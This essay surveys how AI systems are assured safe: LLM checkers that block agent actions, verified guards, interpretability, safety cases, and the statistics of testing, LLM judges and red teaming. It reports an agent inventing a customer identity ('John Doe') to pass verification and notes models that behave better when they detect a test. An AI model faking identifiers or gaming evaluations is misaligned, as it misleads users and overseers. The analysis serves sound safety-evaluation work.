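A language-model *agent* is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as looking up a customer and then changing an order. Since nobody can prove that the model will choose well, developers often add a checker that blocks any action that breaks a rule before it takes effect. A high blocking rate is a good result for the checker, but it doesn't measure whether the agent completes the whole task properly, which is what customers care about.

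In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and control what agents do. They highlight the finding that a checker blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

The finding comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open-weight models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A task counted as complete if the database ended in the right state. A script then searched the record for violations, such as changing a booking before verifying the customer's identity. The checker was a second instance of the same language model, with the company's rules in its instructions. It could send an action back to the agent up to three times.

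| Model and setting | Tasks completed, no checker | Tasks completed, with checker | Completed with no violation, no checker | Completed with no violation, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues summarise the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the rate of safe completion. In the figures from Sah and colleagues, safe completion was at least as high with the checker as without it in all four settings, which does not support that wording. The figures support the weaker conclusion that blocking most bad actions did not produce many safely completed tasks. Blocking also made the agents process two to three times as much text.

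Many of the violations involved invented identifiers. In one task without a checker, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to give personal details and asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the simulated shop accepted this, and the benchmark recorded a success. The script found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's conversations in the shop, where the checker supposedly blocked 94.1% of bad actions. The checker probably missed most of these identifiers, since the two figures are otherwise hard to reconcile, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a checker which only reads text struggles to tell where an identifier came from. They propose a simple program that would reject any identifier that had not appeared in an earlier database result.

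Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating for certainty because it rests on one study of one benchmark. The models were also much weaker than the leading ones of 2026, and they failed most of the tasks with or without a checker. In another study in the same review, a system called Agent-C did better by steering the model towards a permitted action instead of only refusing the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the score for useful work from 66.1% to 70.6%. So checkers don't inevitably fail, but we can't tell from their blocking rates how the whole task will end.

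### Records of development

Step 1 of the argument allows only two sources of assurance, proof and observed behaviour. Assessors of critical software have always used others, including evidence that the developers worked carefully. For a learned model, such evidence includes where the training data came from, who labelled them, and what the developers required of the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) expects developers to justify their choice of training and test data as part of the case for a model's safety.

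These records can expose a mistake that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm for choosing which patients should get extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised their share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A test against cost data would have found the algorithm accurate, because it predicted cost well. Someone who read in the records that it used spending to measure need could have questioned that choice before any patient was affected.

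But the records could not have shown how large the effect was. Researchers measured it by running the algorithm on the data of nearly 50,000 patients. Khlaaf and Ryan's point about learning also implies that even a perfect account of the training procedure does not show what the network learned from it. Development records help testers decide what to test and judge whether a good result came from fair test data.

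### A verified guard around an unverified model

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can't currently understand a neural network well enough to rule out faults in it, so they propose building the system to tolerate those faults. A *guard* is a separate component that monitors the AI and intervenes when its behaviour would cause harm. If the guard is simple, engineers can verify it by conventional means, including proof.

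If a neural network chose the dose for the insulin pump from the discussion of Guaranteed Safe AI, a guard could cap the insulin delivered in any hour and stop delivery whenever the sensor shows low blood sugar. The guard takes a few lines of code, and somebody could prove that they enforce the cap whatever number the network produces. Testing the network, however extensively, could not give the same confidence that the pump would stay within that limit.

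The proof still leaves much to find out by experiment. Doctors have to test whether the cap suits different patients, and engineers have to measure how often the sensor is wrong. A guard that intervenes too often could leave patients with too little insulin, just as a checker can block an agent's bad actions while the customer's order remains unchanged. Only a trial of the pump with its guard would show whether patients do well on it.

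A self-driving car is harder to guard. A rule such as "brake if there is an obstacle within stopping distance" is easy to program, but the guard has to locate the obstacles, which usually requires AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several layers of protection. The first guard might use some AI and be checked by a simpler or differently designed guard, and so on until the last layer is one that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

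How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If a network and its guard each miss one obstacle in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. If they always miss the same obstacles, the rate stays at one in a hundred and the guard adds nothing. Two networks trained on similar photographs could easily both have trouble detecting cyclists at dusk. Testers can find a shared weakness like this by running both networks on the same difficult scenes and comparing which obstacles they miss, since separate scores would not reveal it.

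Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that serious accidents often come from unexpected interactions between components that are each working as intended. They call these *system failures*, and class the Ariane 5 explosion and the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes as either system failures or a mix of system and component failure. Such accidents are a reason to study the complete system even when every part is well supported by evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend analysing possible hazards as well as testing, since testers can only try the interactions that they or their equipment happen to produce.

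### Looking inside the model

Studying how a model reaches its answers can reveal faults that tests are unlikely to find. Rich Caruana and colleagues give a well-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have put them in danger.

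A test on more records from the same hospitals would have supported the rule, because the patients in those records had also received intensive care. A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, builds on cases like this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An *interpretable* model, such as a short list of rules or a points score, is one whose actual calculation a person can follow. Rudin argues that developers too readily assume such models are less accurate. With data such as medical measurements or criminal records, she finds the difference is often negligible. One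 of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS does.

Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from explanations that a second program produces for a black box. If such an explanation were completely faithful, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the black box, so it must be wrong in some cases. For images, these explanations are often heat maps of the areas that influenced the answer. She shows maps for a photograph of a husky that highlight nearly the same areas to explain the answer "husky" as to explain "flute". Sánchez adds that explanation methods can contradict one another, and that a persuasive explanation might increase doctors' trust without helping them spot mistakes. Rudin proposes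 that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

Rudin's proposal depends on testing, because whether a model "performs as well" has to be found by experiment. A readable rule can also be false, and the asthma rule shows that a reader needs medical knowledge to judge such a rule. An interpretable model gives people a chance to find a particular fault before it hurts anyone and to correct it directly. This advantage is smaller for photographs. Her group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but being able to follow a comparison doesn't guarantee that it is the right one.

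### Medicines that nobody could explain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the use of black boxes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and it is still unclear how lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both because they could observe the benefits. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and that plausible explanations have led doctors to adopt treatments that later turned out to be useless or harmful. He thinks careful evidence that a system is accurate can matter more than an explanation of why it is. He would restrict each system to the tasks it has been validated for, which is close to the conclusion that claims must include the conditions under which they hold.

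The comparison with medicine is a good reply to the claim that unexplained systems are always unacceptable. MASAI is the kind of evidence London has in mind, and its results hold whether or not anyone can explain the software's scores. But the comparison has limits, because aspirin is chemically the same from one year to the next, while the software that the Swedish radiologists used already has a newer version. Medicine also does not rely on trials alone, since regulators want laboratory studies and controlled manufacturing before they approve a drug.

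More importantly, the argument applies only to systems that have had a proper trial, and many haven't. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals began using before any independent evaluation. When researchers checked it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had not noticed in daily use because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

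London and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rudin objects to using a black box when an interpretable model would work as well, and London objects to rejecting an accurate system merely because nobody can explain it. A hospital could follow both by choosing the interpretable model when the two perform equally well, and running a trial of whichever model it chooses. They conflict when the black box is clearly more accurate. I would then lean towards London if the trial resembled the intended use, and towards Rudin if the only evidence came from old records like those of the pneumonia patients.

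### Safety cases

A *safety case* brings these kinds of evidence into one argument. Habli and colleagues take their definition from a UK defence standard. It ties the safety claim to one use of the system in one setting, as does the definition of an assurance case that Bloomfield repeats. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators in other industries followed, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. They set safety goals and left companies to show how they would meet them.

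Habli and colleagues propose separate arguments for the AI model and for the wider system, which includes monitoring and human oversight. They add an ethical argument about who bears the risks and what people give up in return for safety. A safety case for the Thai eye screening might include the claims that the network recognises the disease, that nurses can take acceptable photographs in their own clinics, and that patients who need a specialist will reach one. The laboratory tests supported only the first claim. If the writers had thought to include the other two, it would have been obvious that somebody needed to visit the clinics.

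A safety case contains no new evidence about how a system behaves. It is useful because it connects the evidence to the claim and lets critics see the gaps. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that it can turn into paperwork, as the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan found. They also report that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Companies and regulators have mostly adopted them because they seem sensible.

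### Only route or main route

Avrin's statement that "Only the experimental way remains" is close to the truth for some questions. To find out whether a network recognises cyclists at dusk, somebody has to show it cyclists at dusk, because its training records and safety case won't settle the matter and no simple guard can recognise cyclists in its place. But the statement is wrong about whether a guarded insulin pump can exceed its hourly limit. A proof about the guard answers that question better than tests do, provided that the hardware works as the proof assumes.

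"Main route" is therefore the better wording for most AI systems, because most of what their users want depends on the learned part. It would be misleading for a system whose worst hazards a simple guard can prevent. The evidence that such a system is safe comes mainly from the guard, and tests of the AI mostly show how useful the product is.

Step 3 also needs the opposite correction, because observing the whole system may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the most critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and that testing cannot establish such a rate without a thorough understanding of the design. Engineers do not have that understanding of neural networks. If a network's mistakes could kill people and no verified guard can catch them, a developer may be unable to justify claiming so low a failure rate, however good the test results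 are.

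## What a run of passed tests shows

A system that has passed 1,000 tests without a failure may still fail once in 5,000 uses. Statisticians can calculate how high the failure rate could be after any number of tests without a failure. The same calculation explains why Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that testing could establish a rate below one failure in a billion demands.

### The rule of three

If a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%. Its chance of passing 299 tests is just under 5%.

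By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate "with 95% confidence" if a system with that rate would pass all the tests no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the condition becomes *p* ≥ 3/*n*. A clean run of *n* tests therefore rules out failure rates above about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and ln(0.01) is about −4.6, so the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

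| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that "95% confidence" means a system with a failure rate above the claimed limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the tested system is good enough. That probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before anyone tested it.

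Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score. The largest of the eight test collections Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, and the same model would pass it 12% of the time. These collections are long enough to detect common faults but far too short to detect rare ones. Kaur also looked at nine public documents about leading models and found only one rate of harmful answers reported with exact counts of both failures and tests.

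The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't help after a clean run, because it gives a margin of zero. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), Bowyer and colleagues showed in 2025 that such formulas are unreliable for evaluations with a few hundred questions or fewer. An upper limit on the error rate is more informative. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a false alarm rate below 13.9% for an AI evaluation method that made no false alarms in 20 trials.

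### Four assumptions

The rule of three holds only under certain conditions:

- The tests are independent, so that passing one does not make passing the next more likely.
- The system stays the same throughout the tests and afterwards.
- The test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, notices every failure.
- The testers draw inputs with the same probabilities as the inputs in actual use (the operational profile).

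Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that inputs must have identical probabilities in testing and in use, because similar ones may not be enough. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a rare combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A supplier's records would probably leave out time spent in maintenance, so they could contain millions of hours without a failure. A new customer whose inputs match those records, except that they occasionally include the rare combination, would see the software fail repeatedly.

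Some engineers think these conditions make failure rates for software meaningless. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails in 2020. In both cases, a long period without failures would make an engineer confident just before the program failed.

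In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) accepts that stored information can invalidate the calculation, but notes that some software returns to the same starting state after each use. A reactor's protection system can work this way, and so can a neural network that classifies one photograph at a time, since it handles the thousandth photograph as it would the first. An AI agent that keeps notes from one task to the next is more like the program with the counter, so a tester would have to treat a whole series of tasks as one test.

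Daniels and Tudor prefer other evidence, gathered before the software enters service. This is reasonable for conventional programs but less practical for neural networks, where such evidence is harder to get.

### The billion-hour problem

Regulators expect the most critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system failing exactly once in a billion hours would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

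In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. Dividing 10 hours by 10⁻⁹ gives an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures, or about 1.14 million years. Testing several copies at once divides the time by the number of copies. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that such equipment is usually too expensive for engineers to test more than ten copies.

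Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer who has no opinion about a program until it has run for *t* hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure.

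Repairing faults as they appear becomes slower and less effective over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

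### How far a self-driving car must drive

Kalra and Paddock made similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

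That figure assumes that the cars kill no one during the test. If deaths do occur, the testers must estimate the death rate, which takes much longer. To estimate it to within 20%, they would need to observe about 96 deaths. The table gives the distances and, in brackets, the time that the same hundred cars would need.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
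| With no events, the rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

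The last row allows a 20% chance that the test will miss the improvement. A smaller improvement would take more miles to detect, and a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies can't show that their cars are safe by test driving alone before selling them. This is convincing for deaths but less so for crashes, for which tens of millions of miles would be enough. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020. Accident records from cars in service can eventually cover longer distances, but only after the public has shared the road with those cars.

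### Slow systems that can be tested fast

Butler and Finelli also give a less pessimistic result for systems that receive inputs only occasionally. Their time estimates assume that testing a system takes as long as using it, but testers can supply these systems' inputs one after another, which takes less time.

Suppose a system must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ over 10 hours, and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second. If the system receives ten inputs a second in use and just meets the requirement, finding a failure would take an average of 1.14 million years of testing. The average falls to 1.32 years if the system receives one input a day, and to 16 days if it receives one a month. Testing is faster when inputs are rarer because each input can have a higher probability of failure. In the monthly case, that probability is about 7 in 100 million, or one failure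 in about 14 million tests on average. By the rule of three, 48 days of testing without a failure would then give 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

Butler and Finelli thought this helped little with the systems they cared about. A flight control system takes at least ten inputs a second, and testers cannot slow it down to make testing easier. They also noted that slower systems usually need more computing time for each input, and that checking the answers may take longer than producing them.

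Nuclear engineers have made good use of fast testing, however. A reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong, which might happen about twice a year, so passing 4,603 simulated emergencies is equivalent to more than 2,000 years of service. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how this worked at Britain's Sizewell B reactor in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The software was originally required to fail in no more than one in 10,000 emergencies, but experts could not agree that the evidence showed this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup that did not use software. Extensive testing after the reactor got its licence gave high confidence that the software met this less strict requirement.

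Many AI systems are even easier to test quickly, because they exist only as software. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day from pharmacists. At 100 questions a second, its developer could test it on three million questions, equal to more than eight years of use, in under nine hours. If all the answers were safe, the developer could claim a failure rate below one in a million. Carmakers can't test a car this quickly unless they can show that their simulated roads are realistic enough.

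In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and agree that fast, cheap computers have made much longer tests feasible. They still think that some requirements are impossible to demonstrate before a system enters service. They reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They write that when computing time is cheap, the main doubts concern the test equipment and the oracle.

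### Marking the answers

Somebody has to decide whether the chatbot's three million answers are safe. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, so developers often use another language model as the judge.

If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a pharmacist can review the 3,000 flagged answers in about 50 hours. Missed failures are worse because nobody checks the answers the judge passes. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. If it always misses a certain type of failure, such as a dangerous drug combination it cannot recognise, even three million passed answers put no limit on how often that failure happens.

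Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items with known answers. The panel gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Asking the same judge repeatedly is even less useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model on a test called VerifyBench were worth between one and two independent ratings.

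An oracle also needs a definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) covers 9,000 answers from each of several models. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. How the two models compare depends on which of these count as failures. The definition also changes how many incidents a developer will predict by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of users' questions.

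Even with a clear definition, an oracle's verdict may depend on what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing is hit, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct the drive without the braking to find out which, and the answer depends on how well their simulation predicts other drivers. Salako and Muhammad also show that records should separate missed dangers from false alarms, because an assessor who has only the total number of failures can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious.

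### A thousand questions that amount to 300

Test collections often contain many versions of the same question. A developer might write 40 templates and fill in each one 25 times, which gives 1,000 prompts. A model that refuses one request for lock-picking instructions will probably refuse the other 24, so these 25 prompts provide less evidence than 25 unrelated ones.

Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

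1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of tests in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 25 prompts in each group and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones (1,000 divided by 3.4). The upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures would then be about 1% instead of 0.3%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends also reporting an interval from a statistical model of the groups.

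Repeating the same prompt is useful because a language model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of answers even at the setting that makes a model's answers least random, and found that testing each prompt only a few times underestimated the risk. But the 9,000 answers in the stress test of GPT-OSS and Gemma came from only 90 prompts, so they give a good estimate of how each model handles those prompts and a much weaker one of how it would handle others.

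Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found four prompts that led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It did not report how many of the responses were harmful, so we can estimate the proportion of prompts that lead to a harmful response, but not the proportion of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

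The cautious solution is to count each group once. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how language models respond when people disclose mental health problems, reworded each item five times and placed it in various contexts. The researchers averaged the results for each of 42 symptoms and used these averages as the data for their statistical tests. They acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the uncertainty.

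The correction does not always change the conclusions. In *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how sensitive AI judges are to the wording of their instructions, grouping the items by their original source made no difference to the conclusions. But *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that allowing for the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions, changed whether the test was judged large enough to separate some neighbouring models in the top ten. Developers can't know in advance whether grouping will affect their result, so they should at least report how they made the questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* adds that evaluations often draw on only two to ten sources, and that the precision of the result depends on the number of sources as well as the number of questions.

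### Searching for failures

In *red teaming*, testers try to make a system fail. This is often the fastest way to find faults, but it does not measure how often they occur in use. If a tester makes 100 attempts to get dangerous advice from the pharmacists' chatbot and succeeds five times, the 5% success rate reflects the tester's skill and choice of questions. Ordinary pharmacists might see the same failure once in a million questions, while someone using the tester's method might see it every day.

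An unsuccessful search also differs from a run of clean tests because a tester who adapts each question to the previous answer is not making independent attempts. Kaur therefore counts a campaign of 100 questions as one trial. Applying the rule of three to the 100 questions would give an unjustified limit of 3%.

The search can still provide strong evidence if we know how well it works. Suppose a team's method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. It then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failed search divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer would be needed for equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harmful answers is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

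To estimate the first of these percentages, the team has to try its method on models it knows are unsafe. Kaur found that developers almost never report the result of such a check. The second percentage matters just as much, because if a method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure to break a particular model is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The evidence would be weaker still if the model behaved better when it detected a test, since the method would work less well on it than on the models used for the check.

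### Starting again after a failure

If the chatbot gives one dangerous answer during its three million tests, the developer will want to correct the chatbot. The corrected chatbot is a different system, and the correction may have introduced a new fault. Daniels and Tudor point out that a claim about reliability applies only to the version that was tested, so in principle the count of passed tests goes back to zero.

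Test results from before an update are especially hard to rely on when the system is a neural network. A programmer who repairs a conventional program can often show which parts the change affects, but retraining a network may alter millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which answers have changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component probably cannot support a claim about the new one. Regulators have their own rules on which updates require new evidence.

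Restarting the test from zero after a failure can be too lenient, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) show in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. Their example is a reactor protection system that must be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Starting with no prior opinion about the system, they calculate that it must pass 4,602 demands in a row. If it fails on the 1,000th and engineers repair it, a fresh test of 4,602 demands would not account for the early failure, so Littlewood and Wright would require 5,635 more demands without a failure. If it failed on the last demand instead, they would require only 2,033 more, because the system would already have passed 4,601.

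A stricter requirement is a high probability that the system will get through a certain number of future demands without failing. Under this requirement, the test after a failure is always longer than the original. If testers restarted the same test after every failure, even a bad system would eventually pass by luck.

Littlewood and Wright give no credit for the repair, since the fault may have caused only a tiny part of the system's failures. But they admit that their rules don't account for a repair that makes the system much worse. Anyone who thinks this is a serious possibility should ignore the earlier successes but still take the failure into account.

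### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three uses only the test results, while Bayesian statistics can also include what was known before the test. An assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. An engineer might have good reasons to be 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, but no basis for dividing the remaining 10% among the higher rates. When failures are rare, the answer can depend heavily on how the engineer divides that 10%.

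*Conservative Bayesian inference* does not require the assessor to specify a full prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable conclusion. Bishop and colleagues show how severe this can be without any testing. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, the worst case is a 1% chance that it fails on every demand. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as about 1%, or 1,000 times the rate the expert had in mind.

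Clean tests quickly rule out systems that fail every time. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the worst case that remains. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is no more than a small value ε, and let *p* be the higher rate that the test has to rule out. After *n* clean tests, the assessor can be at least this confident that the rate is no more than *p*:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

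In this worst case, every bad system has a failure rate just above *p*, which makes it as hard as possible to detect. If ε is one in 100,000 and *p* is one in 1,000, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 755 clean tests to reach 95%, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. One who starts with 50% needs about 2,970, and one who starts with 10% needs about 5,200, so taking earlier evidence into account can also make the test longer.

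The reduction in testing is justified only to the extent that the initial confidence is well founded. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, as well as on simulations and the record of similar systems. A verified safety subsystem would therefore also reduce the testing needed to show that the car is safe. Without one, 90% confidence in a network before testing would be much harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain unattainable.

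Researchers have extended the method to cases where its usual assumptions are in doubt. If the result of one test may depend on earlier results, a long run of passes might only mean that one success tends to follow another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that in such cases, a few failures can let an assessor's confidence grow higher than it could without them. This is probably because isolated failures followed by more passes are evidence against this dependence.

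Other extensions deal with updates. An assessor may be able to reuse some of the evidence from an old version if there are good reasons to think the new one is at least as safe. Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal to release self-driving cars in stages, so that safe operation of a small fleet justifies a larger one. The Norwegian comparison of two versions of the breast-screening software could help justify reusing evidence about the software's scores, but a hospital would still need to test how its own radiologists work with the new version.

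## Why a result holds only for the conditions it sampled

The rule of three assumes that testers draw inputs with the same probabilities as in actual use. If the probabilities differ, a run of tests without failures can put a strict limit on the failure rate in one setting and hardly any limit in another, even for the same system.

### Thirty tests at night

The overall failure rate is an average over the situations in the operational profile, weighted by each one's share of use:

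failure rate = (*w*₁ × *f*₁) + (*w*₂ × *f*₂) + …

Here *w*₁ is the first condition's share of use, *f*₁ is the failure rate in that condition, and so on for the other conditions. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the pedestrian detector passes 3,000 tests without a failure, 2,970 of them by day and 30 at night. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that night scenes also make up 1% of actual use. The limit for night driving, based on the 30 night tests alone, is about 9.5%, because a detector that failed on 9.5% of night scenes would still have a 5% chance of passing all 30.

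Both limits can be correct at once. A detector that never fails by day and fails on 9.5% of night scenes has an overall failure rate of 0.095% in the tested mix of scenes. If a taxi firm installs it in cars that drive half their hours at night, its failure rate rises to 4.75%, almost 50 times the limit the developer claimed.

The developer can repair the claim without repeating the daytime tests. After a clean run, the limit for any profile is roughly three times the largest ratio of a condition's share of use to its number of tests. For the taxi firm, the largest ratio is 0.5/30, which gives a limit of 5% (slightly above the exact figure, because the rule of three is an approximation). Another 1,470 clean tests at night would bring the night total to 1,500 and the limit back to 0.1%.

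This calculation gives no limit on the failure rate for a condition with no tests. If none of the 3,000 scenes contained snow, the detector might fail on every snowy scene, and more tests in dry weather would not rule that out. The developer also has to group the tests by something that affects the detector. Recording the day of the week instead of the light would not have revealed the gap.

### Reweighting old results

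A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. The taxi firm's shift is simple if its nights resemble the tested nights and only their share has grown. The developer can then *reweight* the old results by keeping the failure rate for each condition and putting the new shares into the formula.

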